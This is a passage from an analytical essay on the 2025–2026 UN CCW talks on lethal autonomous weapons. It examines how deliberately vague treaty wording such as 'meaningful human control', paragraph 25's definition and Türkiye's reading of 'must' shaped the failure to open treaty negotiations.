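This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, under which the Group wrote only elements of an instrument. It now has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the work would require intensive negotiations even though the mandate does not say so. But she recalled that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the conference did not commit even to negotiating one. Beatrice Fihn, the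 founder of Lex International, told the Los Angeles Times (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026) that states had put off the decision for two more years.

### What the autumn reveals about the definition

No government is on record as opposing negotiations in November because LAWS lacked a clear definition. The American working paper relied on flexibility, speed and the adequacy of existing law, and other opponents of new law also argued that IHL was enough. Russia reportedly fought over the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The disagreement had moved to legal form and procedure. None of the changes to the mandate that Løvold describes concerned paragraph 25, though a delegation may have complained about it behind closed doors.

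At the preparatory committee, Singapore came closest to the old argument about definitions when it called for detailed technical discussions to resolve critical differences in how states understood the technology. Its stronger objection was that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can develop and operate these weapons. A better definition could bring those states in only if their doubts were about scope.

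The result is most informative about Russia, which said in 2018 that discussion could hardly advance without a working definition. In 2026 it accepted one, raised no public objection to its quality, and still refused to negotiate. The lack of a definition was therefore not what kept Russia from negotiating that year, though it may have been a factor earlier. The result is much less informative about the United States, which had never made a definition a condition for talks.

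The agreement had some effect, though there is no way to measure how much difference the September report made to the conference. Without agreed elements, the parties might have renewed the old mandate or let it lapse, and the Group could hardly have begun writing an instrument without some description of its subject. The agreement also let delegates spend the week arguing about what to do with the text instead of which weapons it covered.

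The definition may still have mattered, even though negotiations failed to open. The characterization is provisional, so a government could sincerely accept it for further discussion and still want a firmer boundary before accepting a ban. Ten weeks may be too short for a defence ministry to reconsider its position. Under the consensus rule, a single party can block negotiations, so the outcome is little evidence of whether clearer wording had persuaded any of the other 127.

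The weakened report is the most serious limitation. In September governments agreed on which weapons to discuss, but they had already removed much of what the text might have required of the weapons' owners. When the Group starts writing the instrument in March 2027, delegates who want prohibitions will try to attach them to paragraph 25. Governments that accepted the paragraph's scope when it required little of them may then ask to narrow it.

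## Vague wording as a way to reach agreement

Negotiators often agree on wording that they expect to argue about again, and sometimes they choose it for that reason. A government that accepted paragraph 25 in September 2026 while hoping to narrow it later was following this common practice, known as constructive ambiguity. Byers writes in *Still agreeing to disagree*, a study of UN Security Council resolutions on the use of force, that the term is generally credited to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Byers distinguishes five forms of constructive ambiguity and rejects some scholars' view that it is a "design weakness".

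### How deliberate ambiguity works

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and warned of "serious consequences". When the United States and the UK invaded four months later, they argued that the breach had revived a 1990 authorisation to use force. The British government also pointed out that the Council had promised only to "consider" any further violation, not to decide what to do about it. Opponents of the war replied that the resolution lacked the words "use all necessary means", the Council's usual wording for authorising force.

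Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, concluded that the ambiguity was deliberate. The Council's members had spent eight weeks negotiating five pages, and they knew the wording would support arguments on both sides. In February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington reportedly urged American officials to give up on a second resolution and rely on their own reading of the first.

The ambiguity benefited everyone. The British government got a legal case to present to sceptical voters. France and Russia got new weapons inspections, which postponed the war, and the Council remained involved. Byers thinks each government probably also believed its own reading was correct, because the Americans and the British interpreted resolutions mainly by their purpose and many others mainly by their exact words. A government that accepts an ambiguous text is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith.

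Negotiators can leave a question open in other ways. The 1979 convention against hostage-taking neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force in another country, a right governments had disputed since the Entebbe raid of 1976. The 1994 agreement on intellectual property lets states exclude plants from patents but requires them to protect plant varieties, and it provides for a review of the passage four years after the agreement took effect. The French version of Resolution 242, from 1967, calls for Israel to withdraw from "the occupied territories", but the English version omits "the" and arguably does not cover all of them. Some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English one.

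An ambiguous text can still favour one side. Byers thinks the passage on plants does, because the agreement as a whole promotes strict intellectual property rules, and later negotiators will interpret the passage with that aim in mind.

### Confusion and obstruction

Vague wording is often unintentional. Byers notes that negotiators work on complicated subjects with little time, and they may not see that a sentence has two meanings. Ambiguity is deliberate only if they know about the other reading and keep the words anyway. In September 2025, delegates in Geneva discovered during the debate that they understood "identify" differently, so the ambiguity was unintentional at first. After that, anyone who wanted to keep the word without an explanation was choosing to leave it ambiguous.

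Unlike obstruction, which prevents agreement on a text, constructive ambiguity requires all sides to accept one. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging ambiguity in foreign relations* makes a similar distinction, arguing that ambiguity about a country's intentions adds to the risks in world politics but can do good when states practise it by consent. In practice the two are harder to separate, because a government that cannot get the result it wants may push for ambiguous language to limit its loss, and may hope that nobody ever clarifies it.

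### Benefits, costs and a test

The main argument for vague wording is that it keeps talks going. Richard Bilder, a legal scholar whom Byers quotes, argued that even an equivocal written agreement creates a framework that makes a more genuine one easier to reach, and that waiting may only let positions harden. A written text also makes positions more concrete, because a delegate who dislikes a sentence has to say which words are wrong. Vague wording also lets diplomats leave details to people better able to settle them. On 3 September 2026 the UK told the Group that the draft report's careful language reflected its origin in a diplomatic forum. According to the United Nations transcript, the UK expected legal and technical experts to discuss elsewhere what the principles meant.

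But the disagreement usually comes back. A UN expert group agreed in two reports that international law applies to cyber operations, then failed in June 2017 to reach consensus on how states should behave. McLaughlin and Schmitt (2017) wrote in *The need for clarity in international cyber law* that legal ambiguity may tempt some states in the short term but is a poor operational and strategic choice.

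Armies have the most obvious reason to dislike vague wording. Suppose two allies share a stock of loitering munitions and have accepted a rule requiring "control and human judgment". One ally's lawyers think this requires a working radio link throughout the flight, while the other's think a careful decision before launch is enough. If an enemy starts jamming radio signals during a joint operation, the first army must stop launching the munitions, but the second may continue. Each army can say it complies, and their joint commander cannot tell from the rule which is right.

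A court could settle such a question over time, but the CCW has no court of its own. Byers warns that the more ambiguous a rule is, the more room powerful states have to influence how others apply it. Ambiguity can also make later agreements harder to draft. After the invasion of Iraq, the Council worded its next resolutions on the country very tightly so that nobody could easily read them as retroactively approving the war.

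A reasonable test of vague wording is whether it leads to a stage at which the parties resolve their difference or the difference no longer matters. Anyone applying this test has to name that stage, because otherwise they could keep waiting and never conclude that the wording had failed. It also matters whether clearer wording would have brought the parties there sooner.

The hostage convention passes this test, because governments can cooperate against hostage-takers without deciding when a rescue by force is lawful. Resolution 242 does badly, since governments still dispute its meaning nearly sixty years later. Resolution 1441 also fails, because the disagreement returned within months as a dispute over the legality of the Iraq war. Byers judges it less harshly, arguing that a war with an arguable legal basis did less harm to the general rules on force than a war with none would have done.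 The test leaves out this benefit, but the omission doesn't matter for LAWS, where nobody adopted vague wording to give an imminent war an arguable legal basis.

### "Meaningful human control"

Governments could endorse meaningful human control before agreeing on what it required. A minister can understand the phrase without technical knowledge, and no government wants to defend meaningless control. The phrase therefore attracted supporters with different aims. Campaigners used it to demand a ban on weapons that lacked such control, while the UK committed itself to the same standard in 2024 while refusing to define the weapons. China also holds that LAWS must stay under meaningful human control to comply with IHL, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, but the ban it proposed would cover almost no weapons.

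Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" for a major part of the deadlock. Some people take the phrase to mean that a human must keep a hand on the trigger. Others think an engineer exercises some control by programming a targeting function years before anyone fires the weapon. A user might also have all the equipment for control, such as an off switch, but no duty to use it. Holland Michel prefers "mindful" control, which requires the user to be attentive and undistracted. For example, a weapon's interface could require the user to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack.

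This would help with an operator who approves strikes by habit, but less with a munition that flies for hours after release, because states would have to agree on how long someone must stay attentive, and "mindful" could soon be as disputed as "meaningful". The diagnosis is also only partly right. Five months after the essay appeared, the Group agreed on wording that left out "meaningful", as the essay's argument would lead one to expect. But the United States had objected to having a standard of control at all, not only to the adjective, and in November the parties still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

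By this test, the phrase has a mixed record. It brought together a coalition, but the United States did not accept it, so it was never a compromise between the coalition and its opponents. Some supporters did not expect it to work as a rule by itself. According to Reaching Critical Will, Article 36 in 2025 described it and the Chair's similar wording as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. A shorthand does little harm if the rest of the text explains what it stands for, and paragraph 36 of the Group's report now does some of that, with limits on targets, duration and area. On those points governments moved from a general demand for control to agreed measures, although the United States wanted several of the same measures without the phrase. Governments have still not resolved whether people must be able to intervene after launch, which was one of the main points on which readers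 of the phrase differed.

### "Without prejudging its nature"

Everyone understood the words "without prejudging its nature" in the 2023 mandate to leave open whether the result would be binding. They were therefore closer to an open postponement of that question than to an ambiguous phrase, and no army could misapply them. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". In den Bosch repeated it when he opened the Group's last session and added, according to a UN transcript (2026), "Nothing less, but also nothing more".

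The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), criticised the mandate as a long-winded way of letting the Group gather more ideas, far from negotiating an outcome or agreeing that it should be a legal instrument. This was too pessimistic about the drafting, since the Group finished a set of elements by consensus, but it was right that there was no agreement on a legal instrument.

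Leaving the text's legal status open made it easier to accept. On 3 September 2026 Portugal reminded delegates that they had more room for flexibility because they were not negotiating a treaty or developing new law. France, which could live with the draft, also stressed that it was not a treaty. But a government that accepts a sentence for this reason may reject it once it could become binding, so the September agreement is weak evidence of what the same governments would sign. Leaving the status open also made some sentences impossible to write, including those in a paragraph that the Chair deleted because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable.

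The formula probably helped treaty supporters slightly, in the way Byers describes. One of the options before the Group in 2021 had been to take no further legal measures. A request for "elements of an instrument" suggested that there would eventually be an instrument. By November 2026, even the United States was proposing to write a document, though a non-binding one.

Up to September 2026 the formula was constructive, because it let governments draft most of the text without settling their difference over its legal form. The Review Conference was the obvious place to settle it, but the parties used the formula again. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear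 and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The new mandate does at least require the Group to recommend a legal form in 2028. If the parties postpone the question again then, it will be hard to keep calling the formula constructive.

### Türkiye's reading of the 2026 report

On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the Group adopted its report, Türkiye stated how it understood the text. It had prepared the statement to deliver after the adoption but could not do so then. Türkiye asked for it to appear in the record and on the convention's website, and the Chair agreed, according to the United Nations transcript.

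Much of the statement concerns the word "must". Türkiye listed six paragraphs that contain it and said the list was incomplete. In its view, "must" refers only to existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It also declined to treat the paragraphs as statements of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

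Paragraph 37 of the Group's report, which deals with legal reviews of new weapons, can be read in more than one way. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and a party may read the paragraph as asking every state to do the same. Türkiye said that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. If Türkiye then fielded an autonomous drone after a much lighter review than others expected, both it and its critics could cite the paragraph when arguing over whether it had followed the report.

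Türkiye added that nothing in the report restricted legitimate research and industry or required anyone to share source code or training data. It also said the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Other governments described the same report very differently at the preparatory committee the following week. The table takes their views from the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

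| Subject | Türkiye's reading | Another government's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the elements | Not a basis for a binding instrument | Austria: the basis for a mandate to negotiate |
| Paragraph 25 | Descriptive, and open to future understandings | Italy: broad enough to refine while negotiating an instrument |
| Control and human judgment | No standard beyond existing IHL | France: the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems |
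| Non-binding status | The elements create no new duties | Panama: the elements cannot weaken existing duties |

Panama and Türkiye agreed that the elements were not binding, but for opposite reasons. Türkiye did not want the text to add to its obligations, while Panama feared that gaps in the text might make existing prohibitions look weaker. The Group could adopt the report without either government persuading the other.

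Governments also accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" for different reasons. According to a UN transcript from the final session, Greece preferred the earlier word order but could support the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The UK had welcomed the new order because it did not think all of an armed force's controls were human.

Türkiye stated its reading of the ambiguous text before the adoption, so nobody could later claim to be surprised by it. Later negotiators can also use the statement to see which paragraphs to clarify. Some of its points no longer matter, such as the denial that humans must keep constant direct control, which nobody was demanding. The point about a binding instrument is already weaker because the November mandate allows for a binding protocol, though Türkiye can still withhold its consent to that form.

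The meaning of "must" is unresolved, so the report has not yet passed the test. The outcome depends largely on whether the elements become a protocol or a political document. With a protocol, each party will have to accept the duty to review weapons as its own, obtain an exception or stay out, whereas Türkiye and its critics can keep their interpretations of a political document indefinitely.

### Austria's warning about a poor definition

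In September 2025, Austria warned that a poor definition agreed for the sake of consensus could do damage for decades or even centuries. The United States answered that states needed both quality and consensus, and was confident that the Group could achieve both. Varella, who reported this reply, thought that states would have to choose between a strong instrument and consensus.

A treaty definition can realistically last for decades. The CCW's definition of incendiary weapons dates from 1980, and critics have not managed to change it.

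China's requirement that a LAWS be impossible to stop is fairly precise but makes a poor definition, because it would exclude most of the weapons that worry people. Paragraph 25 is too vague. Even with the understandings that the Chair read out, it leaves room for argument about which targets belong to a "specific group". Elsewhere in the report, the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material" because the older term had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", though an engineer may find "material" hardly more exact.

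Austria joined the consensus a year after its warning. It told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, but that the common understanding on core elements was "no minor feat". It still wanted legal clarity and feared that many different national interpretations would undermine international law.

The Group can avoid the damage that Austria feared as long as paragraph 25 stays provisional. It could specify, for example, whether vehicles that join a formation overnight become part of the target, and do so while writing the rules that depend on the answer. If it copies the paragraph unchanged into a protocol, any government that benefits from a gap in the wording will be able to block changes to it.
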